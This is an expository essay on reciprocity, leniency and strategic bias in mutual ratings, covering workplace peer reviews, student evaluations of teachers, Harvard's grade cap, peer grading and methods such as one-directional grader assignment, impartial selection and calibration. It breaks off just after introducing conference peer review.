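Other studies attribute far more of the variation to raters but can't isolate reciprocity. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* attributes more than 49% of the variation in supervisors' ratings to rater-related effects. Greguras and Robie (1998) found little agreement among raters of the same kind in feedback on 153 managers, and a large part of the disagreement came from the raters. But their estimate of the raters' contribution combines a rater's general leniency with that rater's view of a particular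 person. The social relations model would separate the two.

The evidence on reciprocity between colleagues is therefore thin. The retailer is only one company and has no objective measure of performance, and nobody randomly assigned colleagues to rate each other. An experiment that did so and compared the scores with an outside assessment would provide much stronger evidence.

### Rivals for the same reward

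Competition can make colleagues less generous. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) describes a laboratory experiment in which 160 students, in groups of eight, spent 30 minutes addressing envelopes by hand and filling them with letters. They then counted each other's envelopes and scored the quality from zero to one, as did a supervisor. The economists also hired a postal worker, who had no stake in the results, to assess every envelope.

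Under piece rates, each student earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the contests, the most productive student also received a $25 bonus. The supervisor alone decided the result in some sessions, while in others the result depended on the average assessment from the supervisor and the seven other students.

When peers' assessments counted, a student could gain from undercounting rivals' output. Suppose all eight counts of a student's perfect envelopes are 12. If one rival reports zero instead, the student's average falls to 84/8 = 10.5. If all seven rivals report zero, it falls to 1.5.

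Under piece rates, students credited each other with slightly more envelopes than the postal worker did. When peers' assessments counted towards the bonus, they credited each other with about two fewer. A purely selfish student would have reported zero for everyone, so most students undercounted less than self-interest would predict. Students also undercounted by almost one envelope in contests where their assessments had no effect on pay, although this result was only borderline significant. Competition may lead people to underrate each other even when they have nothing to gain from it.

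The threat of unfair ratings also reduced effort. Students produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes when peers helped decide the contest than when the supervisor decided it alone. Only 60% expected the others to report their output correctly. In another laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, larger pay gaps led to more sabotage, and explicitly calling it "sabotage" reduced it.

Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019) found a milder version of the same pattern among colleagues, who may be less ruthless than students who will soon part ways. Their field study, *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, analysed 7,778 ratings among 153 employees of a Chinese professional services firm. Everyone in a department anonymously rated everyone else from zero to ten. To be promoted, employees had to be in the top half of their level in the department and meet objective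 requirements, such as experience and academic qualifications.

The table shows how ratings differed from those that unqualified employees received from colleagues at other ranks.

| | Employee not yet qualified for promotion | Employee qualified for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Rater at another rank | 0 | +0.17 |
| Rater at the same rank | +0.44 | +0.11 |

Once employees had qualified, raters at other ranks gave them higher scores, while raters at the same rank, who might compete with them for promotion, scored them about a third of a point lower.

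Most of this drop came from rivals withdrawing their extra generosity, since they still rated a qualified colleague almost as highly as others did. But generosity towards weaker colleagues can be a subtle form of sabotage. Promotion depends on rank, so raising the scores of people who can't yet be promoted may push a qualified rival out of the top half. Huang and colleagues suggest this generosity may also disguise the harsher treatment of rivals. Alternatively, employees may sympathise with colleagues who still have requirements to meet.

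The effect on the final results was probably small, because raters at the same rank contributed only part of each score. The overall average correlated at 0.98 with the average from raters at other ranks.

The European retailer also limited the number of top scores, yet colleagues there who rated each other were more generous. The retailer lets employees choose raters, including people outside their own team who aren't competing with them, whereas everyone at the Chinese firm had to rate their rivals.

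### Anonymity and group size

Anonymity protects subordinates from a manager's retaliation, but it also lets employees mark down rivals without being identified, as at the Chinese firm. A manager who sees an average of only a few scores may still guess who gave a low one, as on the labour site.

Requiring a minimum number of ratings before showing the average makes such guesses harder, but employees in small teams may then get no upward feedback. One person's favour or grudge also affects the average less in larger groups, and Greguras and Robie concluded that reliable ratings need more raters than companies typically use.

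The main objection to anonymity is that it makes feedback less useful. A comment such as "you interrupted me in Tuesday's client meeting" is specific enough for the manager to act on, but it also reveals who wrote it. A subordinate who wants to stay anonymous might write only that the manager should listen more.

Managers may also take anonymous criticism less seriously. According to *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations*, managers changed their behaviour less after voluntary negative feedback if it was anonymous. Making feedback mandatory reduced this problem. Anonymous praise, however, led to larger changes than signed praise, perhaps because an anonymous subordinate has no reason to flatter.

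### Making raters answer for their scores

Another remedy is to make raters justify their scores to someone other than the person they rate. *Accountability*, a review of multisource feedback, argues that such feedback will have little impact unless raters are accountable for its accuracy and usefulness. *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995) found in an experiment with 247 students that those who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate.

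What raters think they are accountable for affects their ratings. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle had 150 people rate videos of four trainers. Some raters were anonymous, some were accountable in a way that encouraged them to please, and some were accountable for accuracy. Those accountable for accuracy were significantly more accurate than the anonymous raters on one of four measures. The trainers in the videos had no power over the raters, so the experiment can't show whether accountability would overcome fear of a real manager.

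In the experiment at the business information firm, having to explain ratings to a supervisor didn't reduce inflation among peers. When the ratings were only for research, having to explain them made employees take longer to submit them. Supervisors' own superiors may be better able to limit inflation. Artz and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Grabner, Künneke and Moers that supervisors who inflated their employees' ratings received lower ratings themselves.

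### Keeping development separate from pay

If ratings are more candid when pay isn't at stake, a company could promise to use feedback from colleagues only for development, but it would have to keep that promise. Jawahar and Williams warn that collecting ratings supposedly for research and then using them for pay would work at most once and could be dishonest.

Separation also leaves the company without colleagues' views when it decides pay. The decision then depends more on supervisors' ratings, which rose by 0.40 standard deviations when they affected pay or promotion. Neither the 2003 study nor the randomised experiment found a benefit from separation for peer ratings, although neither rules one out.

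A company could instead keep peers' ratings in pay decisions but limit how many pairs of colleagues rate each other. Supervisors at the retailer could veto nominations, but they were about seven percentage points less likely to do so when the two colleagues had nominated each other. Vetoes had a drawback, because employees who had a mutual nomination vetoed were 6.5 percentage points more likely to decline at least one request to rate someone else.

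When supervisors had few ratings for an employee, they gave slightly more weight to those from colleagues whom the employee had also rated. This may have been reasonable, because colleagues who rated each other wrote longer comments and probably knew each other's work better.

Artz and colleagues suggest showing supervisors which ratings are two-way, so that supervisors can take this into account. But routinely subtracting 0.2 points from every two-way rating could backfire, because honest pairs would lose points they had never added and could avoid the loss only by inflating their scores like everyone else.

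## Teachers who grade students and are rated by them

University teachers grade their students, and the students rate the teaching. Grades can affect a student's chances of getting a job or a place in graduate school, and many universities use student evaluations when they decide whom to hire, promote or pay more.

Teachers, like managers, have more power than the people who rate them. But universities commonly collect evaluations anonymously, so a teacher can't single out a harsh rater for a low grade, and retaliation is less of a threat than it was on eBay. A teacher can still do the whole class a favour by grading generously. Outcome-induced bias can also raise ratings, since students often know or expect their grade when they rate.

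Teachers who give higher grades tend to get better ratings. Valen Johnson concluded in a 2003 book that instructors can often double their odds of a high evaluation by awarding As instead of Bs or Cs (quoted in Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020, *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*). For a teacher with a 50% chance of a high evaluation, doubling the odds would raise it to 67%.

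### Three explanations for the link

Suppose Professor Lee's students get better grades than Professor Moss's and also rate their professor more highly. Lee may be the better teacher, and the students may be pleased because they learned more. Lee may instead grade more generously, and the students may reward it with higher ratings. Or stronger and keener students may choose Lee's course, and they would have earned good grades and enjoyed the lectures with either professor.

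Assigning students to teachers at random removes the effect of students choosing their teachers. To separate good teaching from generous marking, researchers also need a measure of learning that the teacher doesn't control, such as an exam marked by other people or the students' results in later courses.

### Random assignment at the Air Force Academy

The United States Air Force Academy assigns students at random to sections of its compulsory courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007 and focused on introductory calculus. Every section had the same syllabus and exams. The teachers divided the marking by question, so each marked the same question for all students. They also couldn't set their own quizzes, so a lenient teacher had almost no way to raise their own students' grades.

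Carrell and West estimated how much each teacher improved students' results in calculus and in later compulsory courses that build on it. Teachers' rankings in student evaluations had a correlation of 0.36 with their rankings for calculus results and −0.31 with their rankings for later results. The teacher whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in evaluations and seventh in calculus results.

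Lenient marking and student choice can't explain the positive correlation between ratings and exam results. Students must have liked either something in the teaching that raised their results or the good results themselves. Carrell and West suggest that some teachers taught more closely to the exam, which all the teachers saw in advance. Less experienced teachers got better results in calculus, while the students of senior professors did better afterwards.

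The conflict between the two kinds of teaching may be smaller than it looks. Teachers' rankings on calculus results and later results had a correlation of −0.68, but Carrell and West's underlying model estimates a covariance of only −0.0004. With variances of 0.0028 and 0.0025, the implied correlation is

−0.0004 / √(0.0028 × 0.0025) ≈ −0.15,

and the covariance is not statistically significant. The evidence that students fail to reward lasting learning is somewhat firmer. Scores on all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later results, three of them at the 5% significance level and three at the 10% level.

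### Effort and ratings at Bocconi

Most Air Force Academy students become officers, so they may study differently from students elsewhere. But Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. Bocconi had randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to a class for each compulsory course. The economists compared 230 classes, again using grades in other compulsory courses, mostly later ones, to measure how effective the teaching was.

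| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in rating of overall teaching quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Teacher's effect on grades in their own course | +0.24 |
| Teacher's effect on later grades | about −0.50 |

The second effect would move an average teacher down to the 31st percentile of ratings. The first effect could partly reflect leniency, because Bocconi's teachers marked their own students' exams, although a coordinator checked for large discrepancies between classes.

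Students filled in the anonymous questionnaires before the exam, usually in the last week of term. They couldn't have been reacting to their exam grade, but many could probably guess it. Collecting ratings early may therefore weaken the link between grades and ratings, but doesn't remove it.

Braga and colleagues explain the poor ratings of effective teachers by the effort they demand. In their model, a student's satisfaction is

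grade − e² / 2η,

where e is the student's effort and η is the student's ability. Suppose one teacher coaches students for the exam, which earns everyone 4 marks out of 10 without effort. With a demanding teacher, students earn one mark for each unit of effort, and each student chooses the effort that gives the most satisfaction.

| | Coaching: grade | Coaching: satisfaction | Demanding teacher: grade | Demanding teacher: satisfaction |
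|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able student (η = 10) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Weaker student (η = 6) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The weaker student gets two more marks with the demanding teacher but is three units less satisfied, and so prefers the coach. If students rate teachers by their own satisfaction, a class with many weaker students will rate the better teacher lower.

Two findings support this account. Ratings matched teachers' effectiveness more closely in classes with many high scorers on the admission test. Students also gave worse ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests their ratings partly reflect how they feel.

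### The reward for lenient grading

Neither of these studies isolates the effect of lenient marking. Berezvai, Lukáts and Molontay tried to do so in *Can professors buy better evaluation with lenient grading?* (2020), using four years of data from two universities in Hungary. HSDSLab's *Can professors buy student evaluation?* (2020) identifies them as BME and Corvinus. Students there rate their teachers after learning their final grades. Raising a student's grade by one led the student to rate the teacher about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher. A teacher who did this for half the class could expect the average rating to rise by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

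Nobody assigned the grades at random, so this estimate depends on the statistical methods. One method, two-stage least squares, uses a third factor that changes grades and measures how ratings change with it. The result is reliable only if that factor doesn't affect ratings in any other way. Still, Braga and colleagues cite earlier supporting evidence from Krautmann and Sander (1999), who found that among teachers whose students had learned the same amount, those who gave higher grades received better evaluations.

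Teachers may give higher grades when they are rewarded for good evaluations. A Hungarian university introduced an indirect financial reward of this kind, but only for full-time staff. Berezvai, Lukáts and Molontay (2019), in *A pénzügyi ösztönzők hatása az egyetemi oktatók osztályozási gyakorlatára*, used part-time and external teachers as a comparison group. The reward significantly raised average grades in courses where grades had been low, largely because more students passed.

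This is consistent with grade inflation, since teachers probably most need to win over the students who fail. But Berezvai and colleagues can't rule out that full-time staff prepared better and paid more attention to students. Courses with many failures also had the most room for better teaching.

Teachers also have reasons other than evaluations to grade leniently. Those who give high grades spend less time arguing with students over lost marks and have more time for research.

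### Grade inflation at Harvard

In October 2025, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education urged faculty to stop giving top grades to most students (Claybaugh, 2025, *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*). The share of As had risen from 24% in 2005 to 60.2% in 2025, according to The Harvard Independent, and was 40% a decade before the report, according to Fortune (2025). Claybaugh attributed the rise partly to teachers seeking good evaluations and competing for enrolments, and not to better student work. Harvard College (2023) had already listed the correlation between evaluations and grades among the pressures that faculty said were distorting their grading.

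Harvard's faculty voted to standardise student evaluations in 2008. According to terryu's *Reaching for the Gorgeous*, an online essay on the report, the scores then came to matter more for tenure decisions and for the job prospects of teachers outside the tenure track. Faculty came to believe that low grades led to low evaluations, but Harvard's researchers found that grades only slightly predicted evaluations, and workload hardly predicted them at all.

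That finding doesn't prove that a strict teacher would avoid lower ratings. When most students in most courses get As, grades differ little between courses, which makes a penalty for strictness hard to estimate. A student who expects an A may also resent a B more than students did when Bs were common. And teachers' belief that strict grading lowers their ratings can inflate grades even if the belief is wrong. The College Fix reports that graduate students who taught at Harvard felt they couldn't give critical feedback without risking poor evaluations.

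Evaluations alone don't explain when grades rose, however. Rinard (2026) reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that 30% of students in Harvard's philosophy courses got As in 2015–16, 33% in 2017–18 and 66% in 2025–26. Most of the rise came a decade or more after Harvard standardised its evaluations.

In May 2026 the faculty voted to cap As in most undergraduate courses at 20% of students plus four, so a class of 10 can have six As and a class of 100 can have 24. The cap takes effect in fall 2027, but Claybaugh has urged teachers to follow it before then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). Some performance-based courses may drop letter grades.

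The cap limits how much teachers can improve their evaluations by giving more As. It also protects strict teachers a little, because students can blame the rule instead of the teacher. But teachers can still be generous with A-minuses. Rinard plans to stay within the cap and make an A-minus available to everyone who does truly excellent work.

The editorial board of the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson objects in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that "a common grading standard should not be confused with a common grading distribution". In a highly selective mathematics course, for example, most students may deserve an A. The cap would then replace inflated grades with grades that are too low, at least compared with those in easier courses.

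Harvard's teachers also seem to be asking for more work. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analyses about 130,000 course evaluations from fall 2023 to spring 2026 and finds that students report spending more time on their courses. In a course on sleep once known as easy, weekly time outside class rose from about two hours to nearly four. Braga and colleagues' model predicts that such courses will get worse ratings, at least from weaker students, whereas the earlier analysis by Harvard's researchers suggests that ratings will hardly change.

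### Correcting ratings for grades

A university could also leave grades alone and correct the evaluations. Wang and colleagues propose a method for this that needs only the ratings and the grades. They write the rating that student j gives course i as

y_ij = x_i + b_ij + z_ij

where x_i is the true quality of the course, b_ij is the bias due to the student's grade, and z_ij is random noise. They don't assume any particular size for the bias. They assume only that it follows the order of the grades, so a student with an A is at least as favourably biased as any student with a B, in the same course or another one. Two students with the same grade can have different biases.

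The method then looks for the qualities and biases that make

Σ (y_ij − x_i − b_ij)² + λ Σ b_ij²

as small as possible while keeping the biases in the right order. The first sum measures how much of the ratings remains unexplained. The second is a penalty on large biases, and λ sets its strength. When λ is zero, the method uses bias to explain as much as it can. As λ grows, the estimated biases shrink towards zero, and the estimates of quality approach the plain averages.

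Without a penalty, the method can treat noise as bias. It may lower a course's estimated quality because its students happen to have higher grades, even when there is no real bias. To choose λ, Wang and colleagues hold back about half of the ratings, estimate quality and bias from the rest with several values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the held-back ratings.

Consider two courses of equal quality with three students each.

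| | Grades | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1 | A, A, B | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| Course 2 | B, C, C | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 |

Although both courses deserve a rating of 3, their unadjusted average ratings differ by 1.33. Students with an A add a point, students with a B rate honestly, and students with a C subtract a point.

With λ at zero, many answers fit these ratings perfectly, including the true one, where both qualities are 3, and any other in which course 1 is better by no more than 1 point. When several answers fit equally well, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared biases, which here has qualities of 3.5 and 2.5. The gap therefore shrinks only from 1.33 to 1.

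| | Quality | Bias of A | Bias of B in course 1 | Bias of B in course 2 | Bias of C | Sum of squared biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3 and 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Estimate | 3.5 and 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The correction is partial because the order of the grades only limits how large the gap can be. If the gap were more than 1, the student with a B in course 2 would have to be more favourably biased than the students with an A, which the method does not allow. Gaps of up to 1 are allowed, and the preference for small biases leads to the largest of these. A penalty weakens the correction further, giving a gap of about 1.18 when λ = 1.

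More students with the same grades and ratings wouldn't help, because the same limit would apply. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true qualities as classes grow, but under conditions that this example doesn't meet. They assume that there is no noise and that biases vary continuously, so that the most generous students with a B are almost as generous as the least generous students with an A. When courses use several letter grades, each grade must also make up a substantial share of the grades in every course, but here course 1 has no Cs and course 2 has no As.

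A simpler method compares only students with the same grade. Both students with a B gave a 3, so this method produces the correct gap of 0. But it doesn't use the other four ratings, and it works only if students with the same grade have the same average bias in both courses. It also requires grades that appear in every course, and among 31 statistics courses at Indiana University, the only such grade was an A. Wang and colleagues show that with two courses, two grades, no noise and large classes, their own method has at most about half the squared error of the simpler one.

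They tested their method on computer-generated ratings, in one case using real grades from ten sessions of a business statistics course at Indiana. The method did better than plain averages when bias was large and grades were unevenly distributed between courses. When the ratings contained only noise, it generally did somewhat worse. These tests don't show how well it would work with real students, whose true opinions of the teaching nobody knows.

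The method could also penalise good teachers. The six ratings in the example would be the same if course 1 really were 1 point better and its teaching had earned the students their As. If course 1 were better by the full 1.33 points, the method would wrongly take a third of a point off its lead. It also would not help Bocconi's demanding teachers if students marked them down for the effort rather than the grade. Wang and colleagues recommend using it alongside plain averages and, when the two disagree, gathering more information before making a decision. They also intend it for authors who rate the reviewers of their papers.

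## Students who grade their classmates

In peer grading, students mark each other's essays, presentations or contributions to a team project, and the teacher may count those marks towards the final grade. Peer grading saves teachers time, and students can learn from judging other people's work. Unlike a teacher and a student, two classmates have roughly equal power over each other.

How often two students grade each other depends on the class. In a project team where everyone rates everyone, every pair does. In a class of 20 where each student marks five random essays, a classmate whose essay you mark has about a 26% chance (5/19) of marking yours. In an online course with 10,000 students, the chance is about 0.05%, and the two students will probably never meet.

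Students can be partial even when they grade strangers. *Scaling Peer Assessments* (Gupta, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 study by Kulkarni and colleagues of large online courses. Peer grades in those courses correlated fairly well with staff grades, but students favoured people from their own region.

### How much classmates reciprocate

According to Gupta and colleagues, Magin (2001) found that reciprocity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in peer ratings. They add that a teacher supervised the process and each submission had several raters. The effect was similarly small at the European retailer, where two-way rating accounted for about 2% of the variation.

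If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, 1% of the variation corresponds to a standard deviation of one point. That 1% could still come from large favours between a few people. If one mark in 20 were inflated and the rest were honest, the inflated marks would have to be about 4.6 points too high to account for it.

An older experiment suggests that students inflate ratings mainly for weak work. In *Peer evaluation* (de Veen, 1995), 136 undergraduates rated a prepared solution to a problem-solving task. Some expected only to rate it, while others expected to do the task afterwards and be scored by the person they had just rated. The second group gave higher ratings to poor solutions, but not significantly higher ratings to satisfactory ones. The average effect would therefore be small in a class where most work is decent. However, expecting to do the task themselves may also have made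 the second group more sympathetic to someone who had done it badly.

Li, Louis and colleagues (2024), in *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments*, avoided this problem by giving participants no work to grade. Their participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, each rolled a die in private and reported the result. The report set another person's payment, which was £1 per point for a roll of one to five and nothing for a six. Honest reports would average £2.50, so the economists could tell how far each group exaggerated without judging anyone's performance.

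| Who reported for whom | Average report |
|---|---|
| One-sided, in a large group | £2.66 |
| Mutual pair, both at once | £2.88 |
| Mutual pair, first to report | £3.05 |
| Mutual pair, second to report | £2.79 |
| Chain (A reports for B, then B for C), first to report | £3.05 |
| Chain, second to report | £2.83 |

Reports were significantly above the honest average in every condition except one-sided reporting in a large group. The pattern fits reciprocity, but the difference between that condition and simultaneous mutual reporting could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

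Much of the generosity also seems to have been kindness rather than strategy. People who reported first were as generous in a chain, where the person they helped could not return the favour, as in a mutual pair. Reciprocity appeared mainly among those who reported second. In mutual pairs, they gave slightly more to people who had been generous to them (a correlation of 0.14), but in chains there was no such link (−0.03). Classmates who grade each other every week would have more chances to learn that generosity is returned.

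### Friendship and leniency

Students often complain that friends mark each other generously. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026), which draws on earlier research and Reddit discussions, also reports complaints about retaliation, collusion and deliberately low marks for competitors. It cites a study by Carvalho in which about 30% of students belonged to a group that considered peer grades unfair, often because of friendship or conflict. These complaints don't show how much friendship changes marks, since a student who deserved a low mark may blame it on friendships between classmates.

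Team projects allow a better comparison because all teammates can rate each other, which lets researchers use the social relations model. Martin and Locke (2022) applied this model in *What Do Peer Evaluations Represent?* to 688 ratings among 130 biomedical engineering students in 21 teams. About 32% of the variation came from the person rated and 20% from how lenient the rater was. The remaining 49% is only an upper limit on favouritism within pairs, because it also includes honest disagreement and random error.

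Even the 32% may partly reflect rapport. If a whole team likes one member and rates them generously, the model attributes the extra points to that member. The average ratings, between 4.4 and 4.5 out of five, may also reflect leniency that everyone shares.

Comparing classmates' scores with a teacher's can reveal shared leniency. In *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026), classmates rated master's students' presentations generously however well they had performed. Their scores had a correlation of −0.44 with the teacher's, compared with 0.64 for students' self-assessments. Equal generosity to everyone can't explain a negative correlation, so perhaps classmates were most generous to the weakest presenters, as de Veen's results would suggest. But the −0.44 is uncertain enough that the true correlation could be around zero.

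### An internship that banned mutual approval

A rule against two students grading each other may do little if students choose their own graders. Gupta and colleagues surveyed interns in a large virtual engineering programme in India, where each intern had to explain the solutions to a set of problems in short oral discussions. Interns who had passed could approve their peers, but the programme prohibited two interns from approving each other.

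Among 238 respondents, 13.4% admitted to approving the person who had approved them. This is probably an underestimate, because answering yes meant admitting to breaking a rule. Another 26% chose the neutral answer, which is odd for a question about their own actions. The results also cover fewer than half of the 583 interns, and those who broke the rule may have been less willing to take part.

Thirty-eight percent of respondents thought at least a quarter of all approvals had come without a proper examination, although mutual approval doesn't prove that either intern failed to understand the problem. The platform also gave interns points for approving others, so they had a reason to be lenient even without a favour in return. Interns who struggled to find an examiner were hardly more likely to report mutual approvals, so a shortage of examiners doesn't seem to explain them.

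When asked how to make the process more rigorous, half of the respondents chose a session afterwards to discuss the solutions, and about a quarter chose more audits. Those who admitted to mutual approval were more likely to want more audits (47%, compared with 21% of the others), perhaps because they knew how easy the rule was to break.

### When classmates compete

Students have less reason to be generous when the teacher grades on a curve. Only a fixed share can get the top grade, so marking a classmate down may improve a student's own position.

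Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested the effect of competition in a laboratory. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In each round they also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, and neither side knew who the other was. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned their creators money. In one version every displayed picture earned a fixed amount, while in the competitive version the creators of the displayed pictures shared the reward.

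When reviewers competed, many deliberately gave low scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, according to *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. Reviewers also agreed less with each other. To judge the pictures independently, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people outside the experiment. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but reviewers rejected more pictures, including more good ones, and the average quality of those on display did not improve.

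Anonymity didn't prevent this, nor did it at the Chinese firm where colleagues marked down their rivals. A teacher could remove the incentive, much as the fixed reward did, by giving the same grade to every student who meets a fixed standard.

### Testing for strategic rankings

A student who gives everyone zero is easy to spot. If students have to rank the work instead, everyone uses each place once, and a strategic ranking can look like an honest one. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test for strategic ranking that uses the connection between each student's ranking and that student's own work.

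Suppose 20 pieces of work have true scores from 1 to 20, and Nadia's scores 10. She has to rank four others, and the honest order, from best to worst, is 16, 12, 7, 2. But the works that score 12 and 7 are her closest rivals, so she might submit 2, 16, 7, 12 instead. This pushes her rivals down and gives the top place to work too weak to threaten hers.

The test has three steps:

1. Calculate where each student's own work finishes in the final order, and compare this with where it would finish on average if the student had ranked the others at random. Add up the differences for the whole class.
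2. Pretend that the students wrote different pieces of work, which they did not grade, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
3. Check whether the real total favours the students more than about 95% of the pretend totals do.

Honest students ignore their own work when they rank, so their rankings should help it no more than they help the work attributed to them for comparison. If Nadia's ranking helps her own work in particular, the real total will stand out from the comparison totals. The test assumes that graders receive work at random and that honest mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the grader's own work. The second assumption could fail if weak students misunderstand strong answers and rank them too low.

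To see whether the test could detect manipulation, the researchers had 55 students at Carnegie Mellon University play five rounds of a similar ranking game and told them to manipulate their rankings. The students' opponents were honest bots in the first four rounds and other students in the fifth. By the fourth round, nearly all the students whose strategy the researchers could classify were putting their closest rivals last, as in Nadia's example.

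| How often the test detected manipulation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, so detection rates of 1% or 2% are useless. In the first four rounds, it worked well when it could compare each student's ranking with impartial rankings of the same work. Without impartial rankings, it compared each manipulated ranking with others that students had also manipulated. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in round five to an unlucky assignment of graders.

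A teacher could supply the impartial rankings, but would have to do the marking that peer grading was meant to save, so the test is better suited to an occasional audit. Its result also applies to the class as a whole, not to Nadia individually, and a real class would probably contain fewer cheats. The test measures only whether students help their own work, so it isn't designed to detect friends who rank each other highly.

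### Assigning graders in one direction

A teacher can prevent any two students from grading each other by controlling who grades whom. In a class of 30, this could work as follows:

1. Split the class at random into groups A, B and C, with ten students in each.
2. Give each student in A three pieces of work from B, so that every piece has three graders.
3. In the same way, have B grade C and C grade A.
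4. Remove the names from the work, and don't tell students who graded them.

If a class is split into three groups, with A grading B, B grading C and C grading A, no two students grade each other. Priya in A might grade Quentin in B, but Quentin can grade only people in C, so he can't use his own marks to return a favour or retaliate. Two groups wouldn't be enough, because they would grade each other.

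A project team can use a similar arrangement even though only teammates know who did the work. Five members could sit in a circle and each rate the next two people. No two would then rate each other, but each person would get two ratings instead of four, so one unfair rating would matter more.

In the dice experiment's chain, people did not pass on the generosity they had received, but those who reported first were as generous as in mutual pairs. This suggests that one-directional grading would remove direct reciprocity but not kindness or reluctance to harm. It can also be unfair, because if group A happens to contain strict graders, everyone in group B gets lower marks.

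Nor does it prevent sabotage. If the whole class competes for the same top grades, Priya still gains by marking Quentin down.

### Making a student's own report irrelevant

Impartial selection deals with that incentive by ensuring that a person's report can't change their own chance of being chosen. Two people can assess each other under such a rule because neither can help themselves by lying.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied groups that vote to choose a fixed number of winners from among themselves. They proved that an impartial rule, under which people's votes can't affect their own chances, can produce absurd results if it uses no randomness. Suppose there is one prize, Ada and Bo vote for each other, and nobody else votes. If the rule picks Ada, Bo must still lose after withdrawing his vote for her. The prize then goes to someone who received no votes, even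 though Bo received one. The same problem arises with any number of winners short of the whole group.

It helps if the organisers split the group into two halves at random and choose half of the winners from each, counting only votes from the other half. Nobody's vote then affects the contest they are in. On average, the winners will have at least a quarter of the votes that the most popular possible set of winners would have. With many winners and a suitable number of groups, the result gets close to the best possible.

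Impartiality has a drawback when people are honest, because the rule ignores some of their votes. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite evidence that reviewers make less effort when their reviews can't affect their own results.

A teacher could combine the two approaches by awarding a fixed number of top grades within each of the groups A, B and C. Priya would then compete only with other students in A, whose marks all come from C. The marks she gives B couldn't affect her own grade, and no one in B would grade her.

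Students could still agree outside the system to raise each other's marks. Suppose Priya grades Quentin, Quentin grades Rosa, and Rosa grades Priya. Each piece of work deserves 70 and has three graders. None of the friends can raise their own mark alone, but if all three give 85 and the other graders give 70, each friend gets (85 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 75, five points more than their work deserves.

A plain impartial vote is even easier to exploit. If Sana and Theo are placed in different halves and each needs one more vote to win, they can both win by voting for each other.

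Random assignment makes such deals harder to arrange. For three friends in different groups of ten, the chance that all three links in the circle exist is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Keeping graders' identities secret also makes it harder to know whether a friend kept the promise. But if top grades are unlimited, the whole class can agree to give everyone full marks without knowing who grades whom.

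Any selection rule that solves this problem must ignore most of the information in the votes. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule no coalition can manipulate guarantees hardly more than a random draw. When 30 students choose three winners from among themselves, a random draw guarantees winners whose combined votes average at least 10% of the top three's total, and a coalition-proof rule can guarantee at most 10.3%.

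### Calibrating graders

Calibration corrects marks for how strict or lenient each grader is. Students first mark a few sample essays that the teacher has already marked. If a student's marks average eight points higher than the teacher's, the teacher subtracts eight from every mark that student gives.

Suppose Tom then marks two essays that both deserve 70, one by a stranger and one by his friend Una. He gives the stranger 78 and Una 85. The correction takes eight points off each mark, which leaves the stranger with 70 and Una with 77. It doesn't remove Una's extra seven points because it is based on the sample essays, and she didn't write any of them.

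Correcting for raters' general leniency leaves in the part of a rating that is specific to each pair, which can be a serious limitation. In *What Do Self and Peer Ratings Really Measure?*, Greguras, Robie and colleagues (2004) analysed ratings in 29 workplace teams and found that this part explained significantly more of the variation than general leniency did. For some aspects of performance, when one member of a pair rated the other unusually high or low, the other tended to do the same. In Martin and Locke's student teams, a perfect correction for leniency would remove only the 20% of variation that came from raters' habits and leave the 49% specific to pairs, although part of that 49% is noise.

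A bias that many graders share is easier to correct than one student's favouritism towards another. In the online courses, the researchers could compare thousands of marks that graders gave people from their own region with the marks they gave everyone else, and telling graders about their bias reduced it. Tom may grade Una only once, so the teacher can't tell whether he favoured her or liked the essay.

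More graders would reduce the effect of the favour. If three accurate graders also mark Una's essay, her average falls from 77 to 71.75, and her median mark is 70. Calibration and averaging both need numerical marks, so neither would have worked for the interns, who needed only one peer to approve them.

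## Authors, reviewers and AI reviewers at research conferences

Computer science conferences use a form of peer grading that affects researchers' careers. Researchers submit full papers, and several reviewers, many of them authors themselves, score each one. A meta-reviewer, also called an area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper. Authors and reviewers usually don't know each other's names.

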